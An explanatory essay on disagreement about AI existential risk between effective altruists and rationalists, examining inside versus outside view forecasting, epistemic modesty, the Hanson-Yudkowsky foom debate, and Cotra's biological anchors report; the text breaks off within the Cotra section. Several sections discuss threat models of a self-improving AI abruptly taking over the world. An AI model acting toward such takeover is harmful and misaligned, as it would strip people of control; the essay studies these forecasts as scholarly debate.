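# Disagreement about AI risk among effective altruists and rationalists, and whether forecasting style explains it

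## Two communities, two ways of forecasting, and the claim in dispute

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with their money and careers. The rationalists are a looser community, centred on the website LessWrong, whose members try to reason more accurately and correct for known biases in human judgement. People in both worried about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) long before most governments and companies did, but they disagree widely about how large the danger is. Some of their best-known writers put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, at a few per cent. Others think it is close to certain if anyone builds AI much more capable than humans. Both communities call this estimate "p(doom)", short for probability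 of doom, though people differ over what counts as doom and by what date.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the most prominent of the pessimists, attributes the gap to bad forecasting by leading effective altruists. In his view, they relied on base rates, prior expectations and other people's opinions when they could have reasoned about the technology itself. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) made a similar charge against Open Philanthropy, the largest funder associated with effective altruism, calling its beliefs about AI "invalidly arrived-at". His explanation depends on a distinction between two kinds of forecasting that both communities have argued over for years.

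### Where the communities began and how far they overlap

Effective altruism took shape in Oxford around 2009, when the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity. In the United States, two former hedge-fund analysts had started the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, later grew out of it. Much of the movement's work has nothing to do with AI. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, cites GiveWell's estimate of about 340,000 lives saved, mostly those of young children in poor countries. She describes the movement's method as asking how many people something helps, whether anyone else is already working on it, whether it would happen anyway, and whether it works when tested. By her account, the movement came to AI safety by asking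 the same questions.

The rationalist community began with Overcoming Bias, a blog the economist Robin Hanson started in 2006. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays there on probability, bias and AI, now called the Sequences. LessWrong opened in 2009 as a site for the essays and the people they had attracted. By then Yudkowsky had worked on AI risk for years, having helped found MIRI under another name in 2000. Rationalists were therefore thinking about AI from the start, whereas many effective altruists came to it after first focusing on global poverty.

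In 2023, 558 LessWrong readers completed a community census. Asked whether they belonged to effective altruism, 28 per cent said yes, 37 per cent said no, and 35 per cent said "sorta". LessWrong has become a smaller source of recruits to effective altruism as the movement has grown. In 2014, 39 per cent of respondents to effective altruism's own survey had first heard of the movement through LessWrong. By 2024 the share was in single digits, well behind personal contacts and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. All these surveys were voluntary, so the percentages describe only people keen enough to respond.

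The popularity of "sorta" suggests why it is hard to say what "effective altruists" believe. Some people who give and work along the movement's lines refuse the label because it sounds to them like calling oneself a good person. Olvera adds that AI safety is becoming a separate movement, that many newcomers join it out of concern about AI alone, and that many people who do the work would rather avoid the "AI safety" label too. People also move between the two communities. Luke Muehlhauser, for example, ran MIRI until 2015 and then went to Open Philanthropy. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he reports an "inside view since 2010" close to the warning that superintelligence will probably kill everyone if anyone builds it under present conditions. He also denies that Open Philanthropy has a single institutional view. He could be classed as an effective altruist based on his job at Open Philanthropy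 or as a rationalist based on his time at MIRI, and his stated view is closer to Yudkowsky's than to those of the people Yudkowsky accuses. Dated statements by named people are therefore firmer evidence than generalizations about what a community thought.

### The inside view and the outside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman came upon the distinction in the 1970s, while leading a team that was writing a textbook on judgement and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of weekly meetings, the team had an outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman recalls asking everyone to write down how long it would take to submit a finished draft. The guesses ran from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox replied that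 about 40 per cent had never finished, and that he could think of no successful team that had needed less than seven years or more than ten. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. Yet his own written guess had been in line with everyone else's. The team carried on and finished eight years later. By then the ministry had lost interest, and nobody ever used the book.

Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky later named the two approaches. A forecaster who takes the *inside view* works from the details of the case, such as how many chapters remain, how long the last ones took, and how able the team is. A forecaster who takes the *outside view* sets most of those details aside, picks a set of similar past cases, called the *reference class*, and looks at how they turned out. The forecaster starts from the frequency of an outcome in that class, its *base rate*, and then adjusts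 for whatever is special about the case. Kahneman gives the example of guessing the height of an unknown woman in New York. The best first guess is the average for women in the city, and the guess should rise if her son is the starting centre of his school's basketball team.

The *planning fallacy* is the tendency to expect one's own projects to go faster and more smoothly than comparable projects have gone. Kahneman explains that his team could not have foreseen the divorces, illnesses and problems with bureaucracies that delayed its project. Each was improbable, but some such trouble was likely, and the records of earlier teams already included the effects of such problems. His explanation matters for the AI debate because it implies that a base rate carries information about causes nobody can list in advance, provided that the past cases faced the same sorts of trouble as the new one.

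Kahneman calls the accuracy of the forecast "surely a fluke" and claims only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies. The numbers are also uncertain. They came from one man's memory, and an earlier account that Kahneman co-wrote gives an even chance of failure, while the later one gives 40 per cent. Either figure would have shown that two years was far too hopeful.

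A forecaster who takes the planning fallacy into account will expect AI companies to miss their deadlines, and should expect safety researchers to miss theirs for the same reason.

### What the forecasting research covers

The other main body of evidence comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who ran tournaments in which large numbers of volunteers estimated probabilities for questions about world affairs. A small group, whom he called superforecasters, did consistently better than the rest. The method he recommends relies heavily on the outside view, but not exclusively. The forecaster breaks a question into parts, looks for base rates on each part, adjusts cautiously for the particulars, seeks out other perspectives, and combines the results. But the tournament questions had answers within months or a few years, and most concerned familiar kinds of events, such as elections, wars and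 coups.

No one has yet seen AI systems take lasting control from humans, or seen humans prevent it at the last moment, so neither Kahneman's work nor Tetlock's directly tests forecasts of such an event. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that the experiments supporting reference-class forecasting all concern new cases of the same kind as earlier ones, as when someone predicts how late this year's Christmas shopping will be from how late it was in previous years. He proposed that if a new case differs from the members of the reference class more than they differ from one another, the forecaster is drawing an analogy and should not cite the experiments as support.

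Other readers thought the difference was one of degree, since even expecting this Christmas to resemble the last ten is a judgement. One noted that Tetlock's volunteers also had many possible reference classes for every question and still chose among them fairly well. That is some evidence that people can pick sensible classes, but those volunteers practised on questions whose answers they later learned, so they could correct their mistakes. Superforecasters have since put much lower odds on an AI catastrophe than AI-risk specialists have, and nobody can yet score either group on that question.

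### "Taboo 'Outside View'"

By 2021, people in both communities were using "outside view" for much more than reference classes. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who had once called for heavier use of the outside view, proposed that they drop the term. *Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021) begins with a remark about AI *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. The speaker reasoned that since no one had ever seen a takeoff, any attempt to understand one had to rely on the outside view. Kokotajlo thought this was exactly backwards, because the outside view would work well only if people had plenty of past takeoffs to look at.

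He listed what people did under the name, based on his memory of hundreds of conversations. The research supports some of these items much more than others.

| What people called the "outside view" | What the reasoner does | Support from the forecasting research |
|---|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | Takes the frequency of an outcome among many similar cases | Direct, where the cases are numerous and closely alike |
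| Analogy | Reasons from one or a few loosely similar cases | None that carries over from reference classes |
| Trend extrapolation | Extends a line, such as economic growth or computing power | Some, for trends that have held steady for years |
| Combining methods | Averages several approaches, with weights chosen by judgement | Tetlock recommends combining, though not any particular split of weights |
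| Deference to many people | Adopts the view of experts, markets or a community | Some, on questions where those people have a record |
| Priors | Starts from a sense that such events are rare | Only where a reference class supplies the prior |
| Correcting for bias by feel | Shifts an estimate because one's friends seem prone to an error | None; Kahneman's remedy was to use a reference class |
| Distrust of the weird | Marks a claim down because it sounds like science fiction | None directly |

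Kokotajlo's main objection was that people had learned that studies favoured the outside view, and then gave the same credit to hunches and to discomfort with strange ideas. He guessed, without keeping count, that only about a fifth of uses of the term involved a reference class. He also warned against the common method of sorting considerations into inside and outside views and then combining the two by intuition, which Tetlock had not recommended.

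A companion list, of things people called the inside view, was just as mixed. It ranged from detailed causal models to trust in a few admired individuals, so someone could claim an inside view without having modelled anything. Both lists included the model that Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had built to estimate AI *timelines*, the years remaining until AI reaches some stated level. Kokotajlo remarked that it looked like an inside view compared with a bare extrapolation of economic growth, and like an outside view compared with deference to the head of an AI company. Since Yudkowsky treats Cotra's model as a leading example of the reasoning he objects to, its presence on both lists suggests that the labels alone cannot establish which kind of reasoning a forecaster used.

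Several readers wanted to keep the terms. Alex Altair, reviewing the post on LessWrong, said that remembering to take the outside view had often improved his predictions, and that nobody proposes giving up "truth" or "entropy" although people misuse those words too. He understood the older rationalist custom of "tabooing" a word as briefly unpacking it to see what one meant, which he considered more useful than a permanent ban. He also thought the slogan had made conversations worse. Kokotajlo replied that some people had said it helped them, and asked Altair for examples of the harm.

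Another reviewer defended the terms more constructively, suggesting that the items on Kokotajlo's outside list all concern patterns and the general shape of things, while those on the inside list concern mechanisms and specific claims about how things work. On this reading, the labels describe an argument's purpose and need not imply that either kind is better or has science behind it. This seems right, but it defends the terms only as descriptions, without the authority that Kokotajlo complained of. Saying that someone "relied on the outside view" is then a criticism only if a further argument supports it.

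A commenter on the original post described a case where he thought people had given a reference class too little weight. Some forecasters had argued that AI systems reached insect-level intelligence at about the time that computers reached insect-level power, so human-level intelligence should arrive with human-level computing, perhaps soon. The commenter pointed out that Hans Moravec, Rodney Brooks and Nick Bostrom had all compared machines to insects in the 1990s, when machines were far weaker. He took the relevant class to be clever people who liken AI systems to insects, and considered its record poor. A second commenter replied that Bostrom's remark was probably a quip, and that his underlying thought, that early AI had failed for lack of computing power, had held up well. The first commenter conceded that careful comparisons of machine and insect behaviour would weaken the case for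 using this class. Used this way, the reference class was a reason to check one step of an argument more closely, not a source of probabilities, and better work on that step could answer the concern.

### Epistemic modesty

Deference has its own literature, where it is known as *epistemic modesty*. This is the policy of moving one's belief towards that of other informed people even when one's own reasoning leads to a different view. The blog essay *Epistemic modesty* (2017) starts from the simplest case, in which two people disagree despite being equally intelligent, rational and well informed and having the same starting assumptions. If neither has reason to think their own judgement is better, it is hard for either to justify keeping their view unchanged.

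Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, defends a much stronger version. He argues that in most cases people should give almost no weight to the view they find most persuasive and should instead follow an idealised consensus of experts. People can still form their own views, and Lewis separates a person's credence "by my lights" from their credence all things considered. For example, someone might judge a claim 80 per cent likely on the evidence but settle on 60 per cent after allowing for the views of peers. He recommends that people usually publish the first number, because others can then combine such numbers without counting the same opinion twice.

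Averaging published forecasts can count one person's opinion several times. Suppose a famous writer puts a claim at 80 per cent and three other people independently put it at 20. The average is 35 per cent. If the three first move halfway towards the famous writer and publish 50 per cent, the average of the published figures is 57.5, because the famous writer's opinion now influences all four. A famous sceptic would pull the average down in the same way. A p(doom) given without explanation could be either a person's independent estimate or one already adjusted towards other people's views. Muehlhauser's alarmed "inside view" is informative partly because he labels it as such.

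Yudkowsky published a book against modesty, *Inadequate Equilibria*, in the same month as Lewis's essay. He argues that the stated reasons for relying heavily on outside views and deference are weak, and that much of this reliance comes from anxiety about status. In his account, people ask whose field a subject belongs to, who has the standing to hold an opinion, and whether they themselves appear humble enough, and they treat the answers as evidence. His target is wider than Lewis's strong thesis. When Lewis posted his essay on LessWrong under the name Thrasymachus, a reader who wanted the site to feature it still worried that people would confuse Lewis's thesis with the modesty Yudkowsky was criticizing.

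One can accept Lewis's principle and still not know what it recommends about AI. Machine-learning researchers, professional forecasters and people who have spent years on AI risk would each offer a different consensus view, and none of these groups has a track record on catastrophes of this kind. A modest person therefore has to choose which group to follow, and that choice relies on the private judgement that modesty was meant to restrain. People in both camps also defer to others. A researcher who had worked at a centre with Open Philanthropy funding told Yudkowsky that many people did defer to the funder's views, that rationalists deferred to him for similar reasons, and that both groups tended to underestimate how much they deferred.

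### Three claims in one

In this dispute, a "sceptic" is usually someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at between 1 and 10 per cent, not someone who dismisses the risk. A 5 per cent chance of catastrophe would be intolerable in a bridge or an aircraft, and many of these sceptics have given money or whole careers to reducing the risk from AI. Yudkowsky draws the line in about the same place. The views he wants Open Philanthropy to answer for include putting the chance of "utter ruin" at 10 per cent or lower. Olvera describes the people above 50 per cent as a loud minority within AI safety.

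Yudkowsky's explanation of why the sceptics' numbers are low makes three claims. One is the descriptive claim that sceptical effective altruists used outside views. Readers can test this against published work if they specify which technique they mean by "outside view". An estimate may rest on a set of past cases, on a trend, or on a sense that doom is the sort of thing people wrongly predict, and Kokotajlo's lists show how easily the phrase covers all three. Deference is harder to detect, because people who have moved towards the views of respected colleagues may afterwards write down only the arguments they still accept.

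The causal claim is that this way of forecasting produced the low estimates, but the same person might have reached a similar number by a different method. Forecasting from patterns gives a low figure if one compares AI with past technological scares and a high one if one compares it with the arrival of a more capable species. A detailed causal model can also yield a small probability if it requires many things to go wrong in turn. Factors other than method may also matter. According to lukeprog, Yudkowsky suspects that concern for what one can say "in polite company" shapes the milder warnings of effective altruists. Olvera suspects that many in the other wing privately see a smaller chance than they claim and project certainty to spur action. She bases this on conversations, and neither suspicion comes with data that would let an outsider check it.

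The remaining claim is normative, that relying on outside views was a mistake because people could have modelled the technology. Someone might accept the other claims and reject this one. If nobody at the time had a model of AI development that deserved much trust, base rates and the opinions of others, though poor, may have been the best guide available. The commenter who raised the insects argued roughly this, saying that people reason badly about complex matters when they rely on long causal arguments, and that the natural replacement for a poor outside view is often a worse inside view. Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky answer that evidence from repeated, familiar events cannot settle how to forecast an unfamiliar one. The crux, or the question whose answer would change minds on the larger issue, is whether the pessimists' models already provided some reliable information about AI when the sceptics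 made their estimates. Forecasts with checkable results are better evidence on that than arguments about method, but only if there are many of them, because one striking success may be luck, as Kahneman said about his textbook.

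## Hanson and Yudkowsky on sudden AI takeoff, 2008

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the argument over inside and outside views to AI in late 2008, when they debated machine intelligence for several weeks on the blog Overcoming Bias. MIRI later published their posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is a sound effect for an AI improving itself so quickly that it soon becomes far more capable than humans.

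Early on, Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be working out how to make it "friendly". They disagreed most about whether a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

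### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson had been working on his reference class for a decade. For *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998, revised 2000), he assembled 54 estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce, going back two million years. Most of the early figures come from population estimates, assuming that people lived close to subsistence. In a later study of long-run growth, Open Philanthropy credits him as the first to look at output rather than population over such a long period.

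He described this history as a sequence of growth "modes". Within each mode the economy doubles at regular intervals, and these intervals are much shorter in each new mode. He tried two models. One adds the modes together, and the other, which he preferred, also estimates how abruptly each mode took over from the last. For the period before humans, he used the growth of the largest animal brains as a stand-in for economic growth.

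| Growth mode | Doubling time, preferred model | Doubling time, additive model | Speed-up over previous mode, preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting and foraging | 224,000 years | 230,000 years | about 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 860 years | about 250-fold |
| Unnamed mode from 1730 | – | 58 years | – |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years | about 145-fold |

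To extrapolate, Hanson assumed that the next mode would speed growth up by about as much as an earlier one had. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the speed-ups in the last column gives doubling times of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. He estimated the date from the number of times the economy had doubled during each mode. Hunting and farming each lasted for between seven and nine doublings, and industry had already passed nine, so by that measure the next shift should have come in 1976 or 1996. If industry instead lasted for 16 doublings, as brain growth had, the date would be 2072. In the final version of the paper, from December 2000, Hanson concluded only that the record "weakly suggests" that a mode with a doubling time measured in days might appear within a century.

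In June 2008 Hanson gave a simpler version in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article for IEEE Spectrum. He wrote that the economy doubles every 15 years, that past transitions sped up growth 60- to 250-fold, and that the next one would bring a doubling time of a week to a month. These numbers do not quite fit together, because speeding up a 15-year doubling time by those factors gives a range of about three weeks to three months. A week to a month follows only from the six-year doubling time in his earlier paper. Hanson also wrote that if the transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling annually within three years of the first noticeable departure from trend, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that.

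Hanson thought innovations accumulate gradually, as people improve one technology after another, but he expected the transition itself to take a few years at most. People who retell the debate sometimes omit this short timescale. Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), summarises Hanson as expecting gradual change over decades or centuries.

Hanson differed from Yudkowsky over who would gain. He argued that no advance in one small part of the economy could produce such a jump, since even perfect manufacturing would affect less than a tenth of American output. Cheap machine labour could, because about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. He thought the machines would probably be computer copies of human brains, known as whole brain emulations, and that they would speed up the whole economy together.

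*Outside View of Singularity* (Hanson, 2008) added that the pioneers of each new growth mode had gained a smaller advantage than the pioneers of the one before. Hanson gave three reasons. Fewer generations now pass in each doubling time, so a lead has less time to compound. People can now copy insights that once spread only when those who held them displaced others. And competitors who depend on each other find it harder to push each other aside. Britain, for example, began the Industrial Revolution but did not pull far ahead of the rest of Western Europe. He expected moderate inequality from the next transition, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

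Hanson's favourite example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse in 1968, along with working hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart wanted his team to use its tools to build better tools, then repeat the process. This was close to the self-improving project that Yudkowsky feared, but the team did not take over anything, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, more than a small team can supply, however brilliant.

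### Yudkowsky's case from causes

Yudkowsky admitted it had never occurred to him to check his theory against growth curves. He thought the right method depended on the problem. If every part of a system behaves predictably, as in a moon rocket, engineers can calculate an outcome nobody has seen. If a new case has similar causes to many earlier ones, and people tend to be optimistic about such cases, the outside view does better. But if the causes themselves have changed, he thought the outside view failed too, and forecasters had to fall back on what he called the *weak inside view*, which meant picturing the causes at work and drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions where the arguments all support the same conclusion.

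His example was Moore's law, the observation that computing power has doubled at regular intervals for decades. The human engineers who produced that trend all thought at about the same speed. He argued that if better-designed minds running a million times faster replaced them, progress ought to speed up regardless of the past trend, though he would not say by how much.

Yudkowsky argued for an abrupt takeoff in *Hard Takeoff* (2008), using an analogy with interest. An investor who holds a fixed investment *m* and spends the returns has received *y = mt* after time *t*, so the total grows linearly. If the investor reinvests the returns, growth depends on *y* itself, *dy/dt = my*, and the solution is exponential, *y = e^(mt)*. Human researchers improving computers are like the fixed investment, because their brains stay the same, whereas an AI that redesigns itself also improves the designer.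 Yudkowsky expected such a loop either to peter out, as improvements stopped yielding further improvements, or to go "foom". He thought progress at a pace humans could follow was unlikely, because it would need returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

Yudkowsky also noted that humans and chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of their DNA but differ vastly in power, which he took as weak evidence that general intelligence has a threshold. He compared AI to the first molecule that copied itself, because nobody would have predicted life by extending the trends of a lifeless universe.

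### Testing both arguments

Hanson's forecast of the next doubling time rests on three speed-ups, one of which starts from brain size, not economic output. The forecast also depends on the choice of model. The model he preferred gives a doubling time of two weeks, while the same procedure applied to the additive model gives roughly 3 weeks, 5 weeks, 1 year and 4 years. Hanson also checked what each model would have predicted from the data up to 1900. The additive model forecast that world product would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred model forecast 22-fold. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a later post by Ben Garfinkel, warned that without a proper account of the errors in such poor data, "every model then fits". When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series broke down, Hanson put the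 chance of that at between a quarter and a half.

The growth series also has little bearing on the question that divided them. It concerns how fast the world economy will grow, and someone could accept all of it and still expect a single project to capture most of the gains. Hanson based his figure of less than 1 per cent mainly on the shrinking advantage of pioneers and on economists' understanding of innovation. The Engelbart argument is a causal explanation of how tools improve, so he could have dropped the reference class and kept his low estimate. A reader of *Outside View of Singularity* identified the weakest point in that estimate. Farmers and factory owners could not hide their methods for long, but a company can keep an AI's code on its own servers, where rivals can't reach it, and this might reverse the long trend towards shared information.

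Yudkowsky's argument also has gaps. One reader of *Hard Takeoff* pointed out that the equation *dy/dt = my* sets no boundary between slow and fast growth. The speed depends on *m*, which Yudkowsky never estimated. Growth can also continue without finely tuned returns. If *dy/dt = y^k* for any *k* between 0 and 1, *y* grows forever while its percentage growth rate steadily falls. Another reader asked how someone who disclaimed quantitative predictions could call a slow takeoff unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that human timescales occupy a small part of the range of possible speeds, and that one can estimate the size of a target without knowing where a particular asteroid will go. The reader answered that an AI would start out tied to human timescales, because humans would do all the work of improving it, possibly for years. In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky accepted that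 most AIs would not take off at all and that a self-improvement loop could stall for a billion years.

The comparison with the origin of life also proves less than it seems to. Yudkowsky conceded that, without hindsight, he probably would not have foreseen life's future from the first self-copying molecule. Trend extrapolation would have failed, but a causal forecaster might have failed too. He also could not think of a historical case in which a weak inside view had beaten an extrapolated trend. His reasoning best supports the claim that much faster thinkers would speed up technology, and Hanson was already predicting an acceleration. To conclude that one machine would take over the world, Yudkowsky needed a further argument that the gains would stay inside one project.

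### Choosing the reference class

Yudkowsky returned to the method in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010). A LessWrong user called taw had dismissed the singularity, which Yudkowsky takes to mean runaway growth in machine intelligence, as one more belief in the coming of a new world. By taw's count, no such belief had ever come true. Hanson compared the singularity with farming and industry and expected an economic explosion. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class of events for comparison, he would choose great changes in how the world produces complex designs. The earlier ones were the origin of life and the arrival of human intelligence. He would conclude from that class that people who expect things to go on much as before end up looking far too cautious.

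Yudkowsky called this exchange of rival classes "reference class tennis" and complained that people could settle it only afterwards. He argued that if an AI takes off on its own, people will say it resembled the origin of life, and if the whole economy accelerates, they will say it resembled the start of farming. He accepted the outside view only for repeated cases of one kind, such as a student's homework deadlines, and was still defending that limit in 2021.

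Hanson objected that he had never tried to end the discussion. He wrote that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that the real issue is how well grounded a forecaster's abstractions are. He wanted each side to say what its categories left out and what track record people had with them, including Yudkowsky's categories of "intelligence" and "self-improving". Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson did not usually cut off debate, but thought he had done so in the June 2008 post by predicting that critics would offer "excuses" for treating AI as an exception.

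They also applied the point to contact with aliens. Hanson thought the obvious outside view was the record of past contacts between peoples. Yudkowsky asked why he did not instead extend the trend of contacts becoming more peaceful as technology advanced, which would predict very peaceful aliens. He said Hanson used much the same reasoning when he expected AIs to trade with humans. The objection is fair, because both classes are reasonable and the statistics give no grounds for choosing between them. But it also applies to Yudkowsky's preferred class, which has only two members, life and human intelligence, and which he chose because they are alike under his theory of optimization. Hanson's demand for categories with a record at least gives outsiders something to check, although no category has a record on the arrival of machine intelligence.

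### Wei Dai turns the outside view on MIRI

Base rates could also make the danger look greater. In 2013 Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency and a longtime LessWrong contributor, published "Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame". MIRI hoped that a small, careful team could build a friendly AI (FAI), meaning one whose goals are reliably good for humanity. Carl Shulman, who had written guest posts for the 2008 debate, expected a good team to demand very high standards of proof and abandon any design it could not show to be safe.

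Wei Dai replied that philosophers have made progress on many questions but have almost never solved a major problem so completely that everyone accepts the answer as final. A friendly AI design would depend on answers to many such problems, and the AI might then make those answers permanent. Given that record, he thought a team was unlikely to meet the standard Shulman described. He accepted Yudkowsky's account of when outside views apply, and asked readers what other reference classes they would use and what might justify an exception.

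Wei Dai's reference class can be challenged, since questions that philosophers settle often become part of logic, mathematics or physics and are no longer counted as philosophy. Even so, given his argument, MIRI needed to explain why its team would do so much better than earlier thinkers. Years later he recalled that he had written the post to persuade Shulman, Luke Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky, but had apparently not succeeded. By 2024 MIRI had judged its main research effort largely a failure and had made policy and public communication its priorities. That fits Wei Dai's pessimism, although MIRI never had a design that it needed to prove safe.

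### How the forecasts have fared

Hanson restated his growth forecast in *Testing My Growth Model* so that people could check it. He expected that within a century or so, the economy should shift in under five years to doubling every month or faster. Most of that period is still to come, but his preferred model also predicted that the industrial mode would become the larger part of the economy around 2020, with growth heading towards a doubling every 6.3 years, or nearly 12 per cent a year. World growth has stayed closer to 3 per cent. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* finds that income per head in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up.

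Hanson's forecast for AI itself has a mixed record. In 2008 he accepted the opinion of most veteran researchers that success by direct programming was many decades off, and guessed that brain emulation would come first, in two to six decades. By October 2026 emulation was far behind. The leading systems were neural networks, programs that learn from data by adjusting billions of numerical settings. Yudkowsky had backed the direct route, which was closer to what happened, but both men had discussed it as hand-coding. One reader of *Hard Takeoff* came closer than either, suggesting that the code would be fairly short and that the mind would consist mostly of learned coefficients.

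No AI had jumped from powerless to dominant by then. Several companies had built comparable systems through a series of increasingly capable models, as Hanson would have expected. This is only modest evidence against Yudkowsky, because his mechanism begins in earnest when an AI can do AI research as well as people can. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* defines recursive self-improvement broadly enough to include cases where humans still do almost all the work. Recursive self-improvement has started by that definition, but Yudkowsky's argument depended on a process without people in it.

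Hanson and Yudkowsky have interpreted the evidence differently. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best human players of the board game Go after a few days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky argued that so large a gain from such a simple program supported his view, and Hanson replied that success at one narrow game was weak evidence about general ability. By 2021, in the discussions that led to his debate with Paul Christiano over gradual and abrupt progress, Yudkowsky was claiming that AI systems could do so much with little hand-built structure that events had moved even further from Hanson's position than his own forecasts had. Hanson's doubt has remained narrower than general scepticism about AI. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes him as finding it implausible that a small team with tiny resources would find a single big innovation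 in software design and that its AI would then quickly outgrow everyone else's.

Some effective altruists drew a different lesson from Hanson's growth modes. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, sees no strong reason why the modes should follow a regular pattern, but calls Hanson's extrapolation reasonable as a best guess. He uses it to answer people who say that transformative AI would break a long record of steady growth and that the claim therefore needs exceptional proof. Used this way, the outside view makes a drastic change this century easier to believe.

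Because Hanson expects no sudden local takeover, he said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) that it was the wrong time to put much effort into AI risk, as people would understand the problem better later. He added in *Foom update* (Hanson, 2022) that people have usually worked out how to control things once they had concrete examples, and that nobody in the year 1000 could have planned usefully for cars. That advice is sound only if the early examples are weak enough for people to learn from their mistakes, and he and Yudkowsky had disagreed about this since 2008.

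## Cotra's biological anchors and the long timelines of 2020

Hanson's advice to put off most work on AI risk is easier to accept if advanced AI is decades away. Open Philanthropy asked one of its senior analysts, Ajeya Cotra, to estimate how far away it was. She worked on the question from about May 2019 to July 2020 and posted a draft report that September. Readers call it "Bio Anchors" because it starts from how much computation biological brains do. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra warned that her numbers were still "very much in flux".

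Her median of about 2050 was still influential. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, called hers the forecast he found most informative in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, his summary for lay readers, though people still dispute whether it influenced the funder's grants. Cotra was forecasting only a date, so someone who accepts 2050 can hold any p(doom). Yudkowsky nevertheless attributes both the late date and the low estimates of danger to the same bad reasoning, so Cotra's report is useful for checking how much of that reasoning came from outside views.

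### What counts as transformative AI

In 2016, Karnofsky defined *transformative AI* as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy added that people who call AI a "4th industrial revolution" usually mean something much smaller. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that nobody had said what it would take for a set of technical advances to match the industrial revolution.

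Cotra counted software as transformative if it would speed up world economic growth tenfold once people used it wherever that was profitable. She based this threshold on the rise in world output growth from roughly 0.1 per cent a year before 1700 to 1 per cent a year after 1850. A tenfold increase today would raise growth from 2 or 3 per cent a year to 20 or 30 per cent, and the economy would double every three or four years. An AI could outperform most professionals at desk work and still fall short of this threshold, so her dates are not directly comparable with forecasts of "human-level" AI. The definition may have made little difference to her result, however. *Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide to the report from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, suggests that she would have used the same anchors with a somewhat different definition.

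### Estimating the computation required

Cotra narrowed the question to one she could calculate, asking when a project could afford the computation needed to train a single model so capable that many copies of it would transform the world. She first estimated how many floating-point operations (FLOP), or steps of arithmetic, the training would take with the methods of 2020, then worked out when somebody could pay for them.

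Cotra started with the speed of the brain. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, had estimated that the brain does the equivalent of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. It has about 10^15 synapses, each passes on a signal about once a second, and each signal might be worth about one FLOP, which gives 10^15 FLOP per second. After comparing other human inventions with their natural counterparts, Cotra assumed that AI would be ten times less efficient than the brain and so would need 10^16 FLOP per second to run.

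Training the model takes far more computation than running it. The blogger Scott Alexander goes through the calculation in his 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*. At about ten FLOP for each parameter, or adjustable setting, the model would have 10^15 parameters, roughly ten thousand times as many as GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. Larger models need more training data, and by the trends Cotra used, training one of this size would take about 10^30 FLOP multiplied by the *effective horizon length* in seconds. The horizon is the amount of experience needed during training to determine whether a change has made the model better or worse. This takes almost no time for a model learning to predict the next word, but might take years for one learning to run a company. Cotra did not know which horizon a transformative model would need and called this her largest uncertainty. She used three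 ranges: one second to about 17 minutes, 17 minutes to 12 days, and 12 days to 32 years.

She also tried three other comparisons. A 32-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP per second their brain has done about 10^24 FLOP. That is only slightly more than GPT-3 took to train. Cotra thought it much too low, partly because engineers rarely match nature's efficiency and partly because, if it were right, companies would already be close to transformative AI. She raised the estimate to about 10^28 FLOP. For evolution, she multiplied the time since the first neurons appeared (10^16 seconds) by the number of animals alive at any moment (about 10^20) and the computing power of a nematode worm (10^5 FLOP per second), which gave 10^41 FLOP. Her last comparison gave the model about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and assumed a long horizon.

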